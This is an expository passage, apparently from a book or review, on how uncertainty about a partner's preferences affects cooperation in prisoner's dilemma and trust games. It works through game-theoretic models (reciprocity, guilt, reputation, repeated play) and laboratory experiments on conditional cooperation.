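Taking turns helps most when second movers have a β between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose 70% of people have a β of 0.5 and an α of 0, and the rest are selfish. Nobody cooperates in the simultaneous game, because even the 70% would need an 80% chance that the other player cooperates. In the sequential game, 70% is enough. But a fixed order can also prevent cooperation. Suppose instead that 55% have a β of 0.8 and the rest are selfish. In the simultaneous game the 55% can cooperate, partly because they would hate to defect on a cooperator. A first mover who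 defects can't end up doing that, since the other player will see it and defect too. She therefore needs the same two-thirds chance that the other player will return her cooperation as a selfish first mover would, and cooperation fails because the chance is only 55%.

If no one sets the order of moves, a player has to volunteer to go first. *Leadership in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Inequity-Averse Preferences* (Abe, Kobayashi and Suehiro, 2014) lets each player either move early or wait to see what the other does. In its example, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and when only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. The population is 20% selfish, 20% envious (they dislike only being behind) and 60% both envious and prone to guilt. The selfish players lead, because cooperating early earns them 1.6 on average, since most players will reciprocate,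 while waiting and defecting earns 1.4. Leading is worth only 1.0 to players who are only envious, because they strongly dislike being exploited. Those who also feel guilt prefer to wait and match the other player's move.

So an early offer of cooperation can be a sign of selfishness. When two conditional cooperators meet, which happens in 36% of pairs, each waits for the other to go first, and then both defect. Abe and colleagues find that selfish players have the strongest incentive to lead when cooperation is hard to achieve, but that people with moderate envy and guilt have the strongest incentive when it is easier. With the running game's payoffs, a selfish player would gain by leading if at least two thirds of people waited and cooperated in return.

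### Does it help to know the partner's type?

Sohn and Wu show that finding out Ben's type before they play would help Ana and Ben cooperate in some games but not in others. They use Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model of reciprocity to compare two societies that differ only in what players know about their partners. In the "acquaintance" society, players know how sensitive their partner is to kindness, and in the "stranger" society they know only how that sensitivity varies across the population.

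In the simultaneous dilemma, not knowing whether Ben will cooperate affects Ana in two ways. First, a partner who may well defect seems less kind, which weakens her wish to be kind in return. In this model, a partner who cooperates half the time or less doesn't seem kind at all, so the share of strangers who cooperate is either zero or more than half. Second, if cooperating would give a defector more than it would give a cooperator, the chance that Ben will defect makes Ana's cooperation more generous, which a reciprocal player values when she is pleased with her partner.

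The second effect is absent in the running game because the other player's cooperation gives Ben 15 euros more whether Ben cooperates (15 instead of nothing) or defects (25 instead of 10). Only the discouraging effect remains, so knowing types can't reduce mutual cooperation. Sohn and Wu prove this for any dilemma in which the exploited player gets nothing and the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is no more than the sum of the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The running game is at this limit, since 25 equals 15 plus 10.

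The loss can be total. In one of their examples the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and sensitivities are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.95. Two acquaintances can cooperate if both have a sensitivity of at least 0.5, which is true of 81% of pairs. Strangers reason as follows:

| Share expected to cooperate | Sensitivity needed | Share who have it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 90% |
| 90% | 0.625 | 65% |
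| 65% | 1.67 | 0% |

This is the same kind of unravelling as in the inequity-aversion example, except that here doubt makes the partner seem less kind as well as making cooperation riskier.

The result can reverse when exploiting a cooperator has a higher payoff. Sohn and Wu raise the payoff for defecting on a cooperator to 9.9, with 5 for mutual cooperation and 0.1 for mutual defection. Cooperating then gives the other player 5 more if they cooperate and 9.8 more if they defect, so the generosity effect is strong. With sensitivities spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.6, both players cooperate in 64% of pairs of acquaintances and 67% of pairs of strangers. But in about 30% of meetings between strangers, one player exploits the other, which never happens between acquaintances in this example.

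Strangers have a clearer advantage over acquaintances when one player can see the other's move before choosing, because a favour seems larger when the giver wasn't sure it would be repaid. In the running game, Ben needs a sensitivity of 0.27 to return Ana's cooperation if she was sure he would, but only 0.17 if she put the chance at 70%. Sohn and Wu find that in their version of the sequential dilemma, strangers cooperate at least as often as acquaintances if more than half of second movers are reciprocal.

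Groups can also benefit when their members don't know each other's preferences. In one of Sohn and Wu's games, three people each have 20 tokens, and each token contributed earns every member half a token. Suppose 80% of people are reciprocal enough to contribute everything if they think the others are generous on average. Strangers contribute 48 tokens per group on average, because each reciprocal person gives all 20. Acquaintances contribute about 31, because a single selfish member makes the other two withhold their tokens. But knowing each other protects reciprocal members from subsidising a selfish one.

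Selfish agents can benefit from staying anonymous. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who thinks at least half of responders are reciprocal offers the minimum a reciprocal responder would accept. A selfish responder receives the same offer, although she would have accepted almost nothing.

Ana may also know how common good partners are without knowing how common Ben thinks they are. In *Belief Diversity and Cooperation*, Lukyanov and Li (2025) study a dilemma in which both players choose simultaneously. Some people are "honest" and always cooperate. The rest are strategic and suffer a moral penalty for defecting on an honest partner, but not on another strategic player. Lukyanov and Li find that not knowing the partner's estimate of the honest share makes people cooperate less if their own estimate is low and more if it is high.

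In the case they work out in full, the reason is that Ana feels no guilt about exploiting a strategic partner who cooperates. If she thinks honesty is rare and knows that Ben agrees, she expects a strategic Ben to defect, so she has little to gain by exploiting him. If she doesn't know his estimate, he may be more hopeful than she is and so worth exploiting. When her own estimate is high, not knowing his has the opposite effect, because he may be less hopeful than she is. At the running game's payoffs this effect vanishes, because defecting gains her 10 euros whatever Ben does. A strategic Ana then cooperates if the honest share multiplied by her moral cost is at least 10 euros, for example if half of people are honest and she would pay 20 euros to avoid wronging an honest person.

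### Trusting someone who may feel guilty

If Ben feels guilty about disappointing Ana, her move can itself change what he wants to do. Attanasi and colleagues examine a small trust game in which Ana either stays out, leaving both players with 1, or trusts Ben. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives each of them 2, or keep everything, which gives him 4 and her nothing. Suppose Ana can't observe g, Ben's sensitivity to guilt, and everyone knows that she is selfish. If she believed he would share with probability q, she expected to receive 2q, so keeping everything is worth 4 − 2gq to him. He shares if gq is greater than 1.

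Ben doesn't know q, but a selfish Ana would trust him only if q was at least one half. If he initially thought every value of q equally likely, his average estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when she trusts him. If his g is 1.5, this reduces the value to him of keeping from 2.5 to 1.75, so he shares.

This makes Ana's problem easier. If Ben follows the inference, he will share whenever his g is above 2 and keep everything whenever it is below 1. She should trust him if she thinks his g is more likely than not to be above 2, and stay out if she thinks it is more likely than not to be below 1. She needs to think about what he believes only in the remaining cases.

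The inference fails if Ana might feel guilty too, because she might then trust Ben only to avoid letting him down when he expected her to trust him. Attanasi and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which every guilt-prone investor trusts even though she is certain that the other player will keep everything. He does keep everything, and he feels no guilt because he knows that she never expected him to share. Real trustees may also not draw the inference reliably. In an experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg that Attanasi and colleagues cite, only 19 of 45 second movers thought that a person who had trusted them was as confident as a selfish investor would have needed to be to trust them. So Ana can't count on Ben to see her trust as a sign that she is relying on him.

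Attanasi and colleagues don't assume that players know the true distribution of types. Suppose all trustees have a g either below 1 or above 2. The share of investors who trust is then the share who believe most trustees are guilt-prone. If 60% of trustees are guilt-prone but only 40% of investors believe that most are, 24% of pairs end with both players receiving 2. If all investors had known the truth, 60% of pairs would have ended that way.

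### What if the prior itself is doubtful?

Suppose Ana is a selfish first mover in the running game, and all she knows about second movers is that 9 of the 12 she watched repaid cooperation. Her best estimate of the repayment rate is 75%, above the two thirds she needs. But with only 12 observations, a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 95%. If she had watched 1,200 people and 900 had repaid, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would start at about 72%.

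She could use her best estimate and maximise expected utility. She could be ambiguity averse, meaning that she dislikes not knowing the odds, and judge each action by its average result at the least favourable odds within the interval. Or she could assume the worst case, that Ben is selfish. The table shows what cooperating is worth in euros under each rule. Defecting is always worth 10 euros.

| What Ana has seen | Expected utility | Ambiguity-averse | Worst case |
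|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 repaid | 11.25, cooperate | 6.45, defect | 0, defect |
| 900 of 1,200 repaid | 11.25, cooperate | 10.80, cooperate | 0, defect |

Expected utility is the most defensible rule if Ana meets many strangers once each and her estimate is sound. Her average earnings from a single meeting depend only on the average chance of repayment, not on the width of the interval. Uncomfortably, the rule treats a guess and a well-tested figure alike. It also gives her no protection if her estimate is biased. For instance, she may have watched students in a laboratory, while Ben is a stranger who approached her in the street with a business proposal, and people who live by exploiting others look for partners who reason from averages.

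An ambiguity-averse Ana takes the amount of evidence into account, which seems right, but she considers only what she could lose by cooperating. With 12 observations, cooperating instead of defecting could cost her up to 3.55 euros per meeting on average, while defecting instead of cooperating could cost her up to 4.25. The choice of interval is also arbitrary, and a narrower one might change her decision. A milder version of the rule puts some weight on each end of the interval. Under that version, she would cooperate as long as the pessimistic end got no more than about 54% of the weight.

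A more basic objection is that she doesn't act on any single set of odds. Suppose someone offers her a bet that wins 6 euros if Ben repays cooperation and loses 8 if he doesn't. She refuses because she would lose on average if the chance that he repays were 43%. She is then offered a second bet, which wins 10 euros if he doesn't repay and loses 5 if he does. She refuses this one because she would lose on average if the chance were 95%. Yet taking both bets would have earned her 1 euro if he repaid and 2 if he didn't. Defenders can reply that she would accept the two bets if she saw them together, but agents often face choices one at a time.

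Worst-case choice guarantees Ana 10 euros. This guarantee is valuable if she needs the money to get home, or if Ben was able to pick her as a victim. Otherwise it can cost her a lot, because no evidence about the population can change her decision. She would defect even if 99% of people repaid cooperation, giving up an average of 4.85 euros per meeting. Worst-case choice is therefore hard to defend when the stakes are small and she could recover from a loss.

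A second mover who can see what the first has done needs none of these rules. Doubt does more harm in the simultaneous game, because it affects everyone's choice at once. If everybody in the earlier example thinks it equally likely that 67% or 65% of people are prosocial, the average is 66%. Cooperating is then worth at most 9.90 euros to the middle group, so they defect. This leads the rest to defect too, even if the true figure is 67%.

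## What changes when the two will meet again?

When Ana and Ben meet repeatedly, each can respond later to what the other does now, so even a selfish player may have a reason to cooperate. But that reason seems to disappear if both know which meeting will be the last. Suppose they play the simultaneous running game 200 times, and it is common knowledge that both are selfish (each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on). In round 200, there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 199 can change that, so they defect in round 199 too. The same reasoning applies to round 198 and every round before it. Each player earns 2,000 euros in total, but would have earned 3,000 if both had always cooperated.

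In experiments, people often cooperate for many rounds of a prisoners' dilemma that is repeated a fixed number of times, and they earn more as a result. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that selfish, rational players could do the same if they are even slightly unsure of each other.

### A small chance of tit-for-tat

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose Ana is selfish and thinks there is a small probability, q, that Ben can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise, he is as selfish as she is and can play any strategy.

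Kreps and colleagues scale payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation is worth 1. In the running game, one unit is then 5 euros, defecting on a cooperator is worth a = 3, and cooperating with a defector is worth b = −2. Their proof compares the least a selfish Ben can expect if he imitates tit-for-tat with the most he can expect if he stops.

1. If Ben ever departs from tit-for-tat, Ana knows that he is selfish. Backward induction takes over, and both earn 0 in every later round.
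2. If Ana has just defected, a selfish Ben defects next, as tit-for-tat would. Cooperating would cost him money in that round and expose him as well.
3. Suppose n rounds remain and Ana cooperated in the previous one. She can plan to cooperate until Ben defects and to defect from then on. This earns her n against tit-for-tat and at worst −2 against a selfish Ben, so she can expect at least qn − 2. If she defected in the previous round, she must first sit through Ben's retaliation, which lowers her minimum to q(n − 1) − 4.
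4. Ben can always play tit-for-tat himself. He then finishes at most 5 units behind Ana, because he repays every defection except perhaps the last. Her minimum still holds if he does this, so he can expect at least q(n − 1) − 9.
5. Now suppose Ana has just cooperated and Ben is thinking of defecting. At best he gets 3 now and 0 afterwards. If he cooperates, he gets at worst −2 now and at least q(n − 2) − 9 over the remaining rounds. Cooperating is better if n is greater than (14 + 2q)/q.

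For other payoffs, the last expression is (2a − 4b + 2q)/q. If q is 10%, it equals 142, so a selfish Ben is certain to imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 142 rounds remain, which in the 200-round game means the first 58 rounds. Kreps and colleagues also prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game. Here the limit is below 500. That is too high to tell us anything about a 200-round game, but in a game of 10,000 rounds it guarantees mutual cooperation in at least 95% of rounds.

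Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose, and the fifth step shows one reason. It compares Ben's best result from defecting, which requires Ana to cooperate in the current round, with his worst result from cooperating, which requires her to defect. But Ana's move in that round doesn't depend on Ben's, and defecting gains him 2 units whether she cooperates or defects. Correcting this alone lowers the bound from 142 to 112. The earlier steps are loose too. If Ana were certain that Ben played tit-for-tat, the bound would still allow defection in the last 17 rounds, although she would gain by defecting only in the last one.

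An exact answer is easier to find if Ana moves first in every round and Ben either reciprocates her move or is selfish. In the last round she needs a two-thirds chance that he reciprocates, as in a single meeting. Suppose two rounds remain and her belief that he reciprocates, q, is below two thirds. If a selfish Ben always returned her cooperation now, she would learn nothing and would defect in the last round, so he would gain nothing by cooperating. If he never returned it, a single cooperative reply would convince her that he reciprocates, so he would gain by giving one. In equilibrium, a selfish Ben therefore cooperates just often enough for a cooperative reply to raise her belief to two thirds. By Bayes' rule, the chance of such a reply is q divided by two thirds. She cooperates if that chance is at least two thirds, so q must be at least 4/9, or 44%. Each additional round multiplies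 the required q by two thirds.

The table shows how many rounds from the end a selfish Ben might stop imitating.

| Chance that Ben is not selfish | Simultaneous moves (upper bound) | Ana moves first (exact) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 2 |
| 10% | 142 | 6 |
| 1% | 1,402 | 12 |

Small doubts therefore have a much larger effect than the bound suggests, at least when the players take turns. They also matter when the players will meet only a few times. Kölle and colleagues found that 44% of players were prosocial. If that share of people reciprocate, a selfish first mover defects when there is only one meeting. With two meetings, cooperating and defecting at the start are about equally good for her, and with three she starts by cooperating.

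Cooperation can survive until near the end even if Ana knows that Ben is selfish, as long as his selfishness is not common knowledge. Kreps and colleagues consider a case in which Ben isn't sure that she knows. He plays tit-for-tat until near the end in the hope of deceiving her, and she pretends to be deceived because the pretence benefits her too. The same thing happens if Ben knows that she knows, but she isn't sure that he does.

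### Doubt about tastes

A Ben who can play only tit-for-tat is odd, because his behaviour doesn't follow from any preferences over the outcomes of a single round. In a second model, Kreps and colleagues replace him with a more familiar character, the prosocial player. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is prosocial, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. Either player would take a defection as proof that the other is selfish, and would defect from then on.

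This result is weaker than the first because it needs doubt on both sides. If everyone knows that Ana is selfish, they also know that she will defect in the last round. A prosocial Ben only wants to match cooperation, so he will defect in that round too, and the backward argument applies again. A tit-for-tat player would have blocked the argument, because he would have cooperated in the last round if Ana had cooperated in the one before. Taking turns also blocks it when there is doubt only about Ben, because a prosocial Ben who moves second can match a cooperative move he has already seen.

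The second weakness is that cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Mutual defection is an equilibrium in a single meeting, even between two players who know that both are prosocial, and it remains one when the game is repeated.

The choice of type matters in the tit-for-tat model too. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show that a modeller who varies the unusual type, while keeping its probability tiny, can support almost any result that gives both players more than they could secure alone. Suppose Ben might be a type who cooperates in three rounds out of four, defects in the fourth, and defects forever if Ana ever fails to cooperate. If Ana always cooperates with this type, she earns an average of 11.25 euros a round and he earns 17.50. That is more than the 10 euros she would earn from mutual defection,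 so in a long enough game a selfish Ben could profit from imitating this type. Ana therefore needs some idea of what else Ben might be, as well as knowing that he may not be simply selfish.

### When nobody knows which round is the last

Most relationships have no agreed final round. Suppose that after each round Ana and Ben play again with probability δ, the continuation probability. Backward induction then has no last round to start from, because any round may be followed by another.

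Suppose Ben will cooperate until Ana crosses him and then defect forever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. If she is selfish and defects, she gains 10 euros now (25 instead of 15) and loses 5 in every later round (10 instead of 15). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so she cooperates if

5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10

which means that δ must be at least two thirds. At that value the relationship lasts three rounds on average, including the current one.

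Ana may not be sure that Ben will cooperate in the first place. Let p be the probability that he plays grim trigger, and suppose that he otherwise always defects. Cooperating in the first round costs her 10 euros in both cases: she forgoes 10 if he cooperates and loses 10 if he defects. It brings her 5 euros in each later round, but only if he is a cooperator. So she cooperates if p × 5 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 10, or

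p ≥ 2(1 − δ)/δ

| Continuation probability | Average number of rounds | Confidence a selfish Ana needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 3 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 11% |

At the two-thirds threshold, cooperation therefore makes sense only if she is certain of Ben, while at a continuation probability of 0.8, even odds are enough. The laboratory evidence fits this distinction. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 studies and found high cooperation only where cooperating was a good choice even for players who were quite unsure of their partners.

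Ana may also not know how patient Ben is. A player who discounts future money acts as if the continuation probability were lower. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2018) studies players who don't know how much their partners value the future and who choose between grim trigger and constant defection. The more patient a player is, the less confident they need to be in their partner to cooperate. So even if Ana knows that Ben is patient enough to cooperate with a partner he trusts, she still has to consider whether he is confident enough about her, given how patient he is.

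In the running game, suppose that a third of people act as if δ were 0.5, a third as if it were 0.8 and a third as if it were 0.9. The first group never cooperates. If the other two groups do, the chance of meeting a cooperator is 67%, which is enough for both. If only the most patient third cooperates, the chance is 33%, which is enough for them because they need 22%, but too low for the middle group, who need 50%. Both patterns are equilibria, so if Ben is in the middle group, he may cooperate or defect depending on what he thinks others in that group do.

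### Private tastes and a shared future

A selfish player cooperates only to gain in later rounds, while a prosocial player also values mutual cooperation in the current one. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* (Kartal and Müller, 2018) combines the two motives. Its players differ in their taste for cooperation, know only their own taste, and choose between always defecting and a conditional strategy such as tit-for-tat or grim trigger. In equilibrium, players whose taste for cooperation exceeds a cutoff choose the conditional strategy. The cutoff depends on their risk of meeting a player who always defects, which in turn depends on the share of players above the cutoff.

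Inequity aversion provides a convenient example. Let β again measure how much a player dislikes being ahead, and suppose that nobody minds being behind. A player then cooperates if

p ≥ 10 / (25β + 5δ/(1 − δ))

The two terms at the bottom are the player's taste and the value of the future, and either can make up for a lack of the other. In the population described earlier, 45% of people have a β of 0.8, 20% have a β of 0.6 and 35% are selfish, and nobody cooperates in a single simultaneous meeting. The next table shows what happens to this population as the future becomes more important.

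| Continuation probability | Confidence needed if β is 0.8 | If β is 0.6 | If selfish | Largest share who can cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | Never cooperates | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | Never cooperates | 65% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 38% | 86% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 29% | 50% | 100% |

A continuation probability of 0.5 is too low for two selfish players to cooperate. But it reassures the middle group enough to cooperate, and their cooperation reassures the most prosocial group. At 0.7, the prosocial 65% cooperate in one equilibrium and everyone cooperates in another. At 0.8, the 65% are numerous enough to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players too, so the first equilibrium disappears. Universal defection is an equilibrium at all three probabilities. Kartal and Müller base several of their predictions on the most cooperative equilibrium, so their model is a more reliable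 guide to how much cooperation is possible than to how much will occur.

In the model, when Ana is unsure of Ben, the payoff for cooperating with a defector strongly affects how confident in him she must be to cooperate. If she got 5 euros instead of nothing when he exploited her, the confidence she would need at a continuation probability of 0.8 would fall from 50% to 33%. In the theory of selfish players with no doubts about each other, this payoff doesn't affect the two-thirds threshold, since two cooperators never receive it. Someone who wants to encourage cooperation between strangers can therefore try to reduce the loss from the first betrayal as well as lengthen the relationship.

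### Starting small

Starting with low stakes can reduce the loss from the first betrayal. If Ana and Ben play their first round for a tenth of the usual amounts, Ana risks 1 euro instead of 10. An employer might do the same by giving a new team small tasks before large ones.

However, a small trial may not expose a selfish partner who knows that a larger round will follow, because he gives up little by cooperating in the trial. Suppose Ana moves first in a trial at a tenth of the stakes and again in one full-sized round. A selfish Ben gives up 1 euro by returning her cooperation in the trial. If this persuades her to cooperate in the full round, he gains 15 euros there, because he gets 25 instead of 10. He should therefore return her cooperation in the trial if doing so raises the chance that she cooperates later by more than 1 in 15. If doing so guaranteed her later cooperation, the trial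 would expose him only if its stakes were more than one and a half times those of the main round.

Small stakes also let cautious cooperators show, at little risk, that they are willing to cooperate. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, study a dilemma that two people play twice, with a fixed total at stake over the two rounds. Each person has a private cutoff and prefers to cooperate in a single game if the partner's chance of cooperating is above it. In their worked example, a quarter of people always want to cooperate, a quarter never do, and the cutoffs of the other half are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

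If all the stakes are in one round, half the population cooperates. As the designer moves money to the second round, cooperating in the first puts less money at risk for the sake of a more valuable future, so more of the conditional cooperators do it. When the second round is worth twice as much as the first, all of them cooperate in the first round, bringing the total to 75% of the population. The people who would never cooperate in a single game still don't cooperate in the first round, so two people who both cooperated can trust each other completely in the second.

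If the designer raises the value of the second round further, imitators appear. When the second round is worth 4.5 times as much as the first, 87.5% of people cooperate in the first round, and one in seven of them is an imitator. After mutual cooperation, a third of the first-round cooperators defect in the second round. More than half of these defectors would have cooperated if they had been sure of their partner, but they are wary of imitators.

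Andreoni and Samuelson tested the model with 110 students, who played 1,100 of these two-round games. In each round a student could either take some points or give the partner three times as many. First-round cooperation rose from 13% when all the stakes were in the first round to 78% when nine tenths of them were in the second. Pairs earned most when 60% of the stakes were in the second round, about 33 points of a possible 60. They earned about 25 when everything was in one round. Based on a curve fitted to all the results, the best second round was one and a half to two times the size of the first. In *Starting Small* (2016), Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson later let players set the stakes themselves. The players chose to start small and gained more from it than when the experimenters imposed the same split.

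The results are good evidence that starting small raises earnings but poor evidence that it identifies trustworthy partners. Among games with something at stake in both rounds, both players cooperated in the first round of 232, and both cooperated again in only 26 of those. Overall, 23% of first-round cooperators cooperated in the second round, compared with 17% of first-round defectors. This comparison understates how much a first move revealed, because it combines all the ways of splitting the stakes, and people cooperated more readily in whichever round had lower stakes. Even so, a player who expected a first-round cooperator to cooperate again would usually have been wrong.

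### What imitation hides

Reuben and Suetens, in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, distinguish strategic cooperation, which people undertake only because of future interaction, from cooperation that isn't forward looking. A reputation motive makes the two look the same. Suppose Ana moves first in a game of 20 rounds and thinks there is a 10% chance that Ben is a reciprocator. For the first 14 rounds, a selfish Ben returns her cooperation every time, as a reciprocator would, so her posterior stays at 10%. If he keeps cooperating, it rises to 13%, 20%, 30%, 44% and finally 67% before the last round. Ana learns almost nothing from his cooperation until near the end, when she has few rounds left to use what she learns.

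This ignorance does her no harm while the relationship lasts. She earns 15 euros a round from a partner who is probably selfish, rather than the 10 she would get if he acted selfishly. But she knows no more than she did before they met about how he will behave when he has nothing to gain from a good reputation. She could be harmed if she relies on his record in those situations, for example by lending him money just before he moves abroad or recommending him to a friend who will deal with him only once.

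Imitation also causes problems for partners who really are prosocial. *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (Dijkstra and van Assen, 2016) analyses players who place a private, possibly negative, premium on mutual cooperation. It shows that a simultaneous game of more than two rounds has no equilibrium in which the players who prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner always cooperate with each other while everyone else always defects. If early cooperation proved good intentions, partners would reward it, so selfish players would have a reason to fake it.

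In one example, nobody would cooperate if the game were played once. If it is played twice, there is an equilibrium in which 48% of people cooperate in the first round. Of these, 21% would rather exploit a cooperator and will defect in the second round. Another 15% would prefer mutual cooperation but defect in the second round because they are afraid of meeting one of the 21%. So a player who cooperates once and then defects may not have been selfish all along.

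A cooperative move is weaker evidence that a player is prosocial when the players are likely to meet again, because people who aren't prosocial then have more reason to cooperate too. In the population of the last table, 65% of people are prosocial. If the continuation probability is 0.5 and only prosocial people cooperate, one cooperative move raises Ana's belief that Ben is prosocial from 65% to 100%. If the probability is 0.8 and everyone cooperates, her belief is still 65% after eleven cooperative moves.

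## What do people do when they are unsure of a partner?

People can make the same move because of their preferences, beliefs or strategies, so experimenters try to tell these apart by holding one constant while changing another, though some designs do this better than others.

### What would people do if they knew?

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr used a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for a group, to measure people's willingness to cooperate independently of what they expect others to do. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) applied this method to 140 students in Zürich. Each member of a group of four had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. A contributed token earned every member 0.4, so it was worth 1.6 to the group but cost the giver a net 0.6.

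Each student first chose a contribution without knowing the others'. They then filled in a table stating how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. One randomly selected member of each group had their table count, and the other three members' first decisions determined which line applied. Any line could affect real earnings, so students had a reason to fill in each one honestly, and they could do so without guessing what the others would give.

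By this measure, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, and 23% were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others gave. Another 12% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and 10% fitted no pattern.

The same students also played ten ordinary rounds, with new groups each time, and stated in every round what they expected the others to give. Contributions began at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 a round. Free riders are the obvious suspects, but Fischbacher and Gächter found that they weren't needed to explain the decline. The average table in their data was close to

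contribution = 0.96 + 0.425 × average contribution of the others

so a typical student who expected 8 tokens was willing to give only 4.4. If everyone followed this formula and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, giving would fall from 8 tokens to 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1, and settle near 1.7. A group can therefore lose most of its cooperation even if every member is a conditional cooperator, as long as each prefers to give a little less than the rest.

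The actual decline was slower, partly because people revised their expectations slowly. A student's new expectation put a weight of about 0.42 on what the others had just given and 0.57 on the student's previous expectation. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who updated this way but gave as much as they expected others to give, contributions stayed level, so the slow updating didn't cause the decline.

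In half of the sessions, students played the ten rounds before filling in the tables. They had just watched cooperation collapse, but they filled in the tables much as the others did, so the experience seems to have changed what they expected of people but not how they wanted to respond. But the tables only partly predicted actual contributions. Students who fitted one of the patterns contributed about midway between the amount their table implied and the amount they expected others to give, and in the early rounds their contributions were closer to what they expected from others. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some students gave extra to keep others hopeful, a strategic motive that the tables don't measure.

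Some contributions may be mistakes rather than kindness or strategy. A selfish player would contribute nothing, and contributions can't be negative, so any mistake such a player makes looks like generosity. In *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey attributed contributions to random variation in behaviour and a few altruists, and found that playing with the same group throughout made almost no difference. Fischbacher and Gächter guarded against confusion by making every student answer ten questions about the payoffs correctly before starting. But people who understand a game can still play it badly. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robots, and some showed a persistent bias towards cooperation even though they had no human partner to be kind to.

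### Do expectations follow the incentives?

In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had 348 students in California each play the game only once. Defecting on a cooperator paid 7 dollars, cooperating with a defector paid 1, and mutual defection paid 2 each. Only the reward for mutual cooperation varied between sessions. After choosing, players guessed what share of people in the room had cooperated, and earned 3 dollars if they came within five percentage points. Another 199 people, who never played, read the instructions and guessed too.

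| Reward for mutual cooperation | Cooperated | Players' average guess | Non-players' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 23% | 32% | 46% |
| $4 | 34% | 43% | 53% |
| $5 | 51% | 48% | 56% |
| $6 | 60% | 58% | 63% |

Players' choices closely followed how much cooperation they expected. Of the 24 players who expected less than 10% cooperation, one cooperated. All 12 who expected at least 90% cooperated. An extra dollar of reward raised the cooperation rate by about 12 percentage points overall, but only by 3 or 4 points among players with the same stated belief. Taken at face value, this means that a higher reward increases cooperation mostly by making people more confident that others will cooperate.

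The order of the questions is a reason for doubt, because a player who has just defected may say that others did too in order to justify the choice. The non-players had nothing to justify, and their guesses about cooperation also rose with the reward, so people do foresee that better incentives bring more cooperation. But the non-players were more optimistic than the players at every reward. The two groups were similar people looking at the same game, so they should have agreed if their guesses simply reflected what they already believed. Choosing seems to have changed what people said they believed, perhaps because it made defectors look for excuses, or because playing for money made all the players think harder about the temptation to defect. Charness and colleagues think that beliefs and actions affect each other, and they cite work by Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker that used a statistical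 technique to establish a causal link between the two.

Beliefs about others also can't fully explain cooperation. Students with higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, expected less cooperation from others but cooperated more themselves. This is some evidence against the idea that cooperators are mainly people who misunderstood the game.

An agent that chooses its prior simply by imagining how a stranger would behave at the running game's stakes is likely to be too hopeful. As the last column of the table shows, outsiders guessed twice the true cooperation rate in the harshest game, though they were nearly right in the mildest. The running game is close to the harsh end, because mutual cooperation pays only 5 euros more than mutual defection, a fifth of the 25 euros between the best and worst payoffs. That fraction was a sixth in the 3-dollar game and a third in the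 4-dollar game.

### What happens when people meet their own kind?

Kölle and colleagues varied the partners rather than the payoffs. They first asked 1,074 students in Cologne and Bonn how they would respond to cooperation in a single sequential dilemma. They classified the 44% who would cooperate in return as prosocial and everyone else as selfish, so the selfish group includes people who care somewhat about others but not enough to give up 10 euros.

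The experimenters then formed groups, typically of ten, that were all prosocial, all selfish or mixed. People played twenty repeated games in the simultaneous version within their group, with a new partner for each game. The continuation probability was 0.6, just below the two thirds needed for selfish players to benefit from cooperating. In the main experiment, participants learned how the others in their group had answered the earlier question. In the second, they were told nothing about how the groups had been formed. In the third, they again learned the others' answers, but the continuation probability was 0.8. The table shows the share of people who cooperated in the first round, averaged over the twenty games.

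| | Prosocial groups | Mixed groups | Selfish groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.6, announced | 72% | 35% | 18% |
| Probability 0.6, not announced | 68% | 46% | 22% |
| Probability 0.8, announced | 85% | 67% | 40% |

The gap between prosocial and selfish groups didn't close with experience or in later rounds. Intelligence doesn't explain the gap, since the two types did equally well on a reasoning test. Prosocial participants did follow a rule more closely, however. Kölle and colleagues asked participants to divide 50 balls between two urns and told them that the rule was to use the urn that paid less. Prosocial participants put an average of 23 balls in that urn, and selfish participants put in 15.

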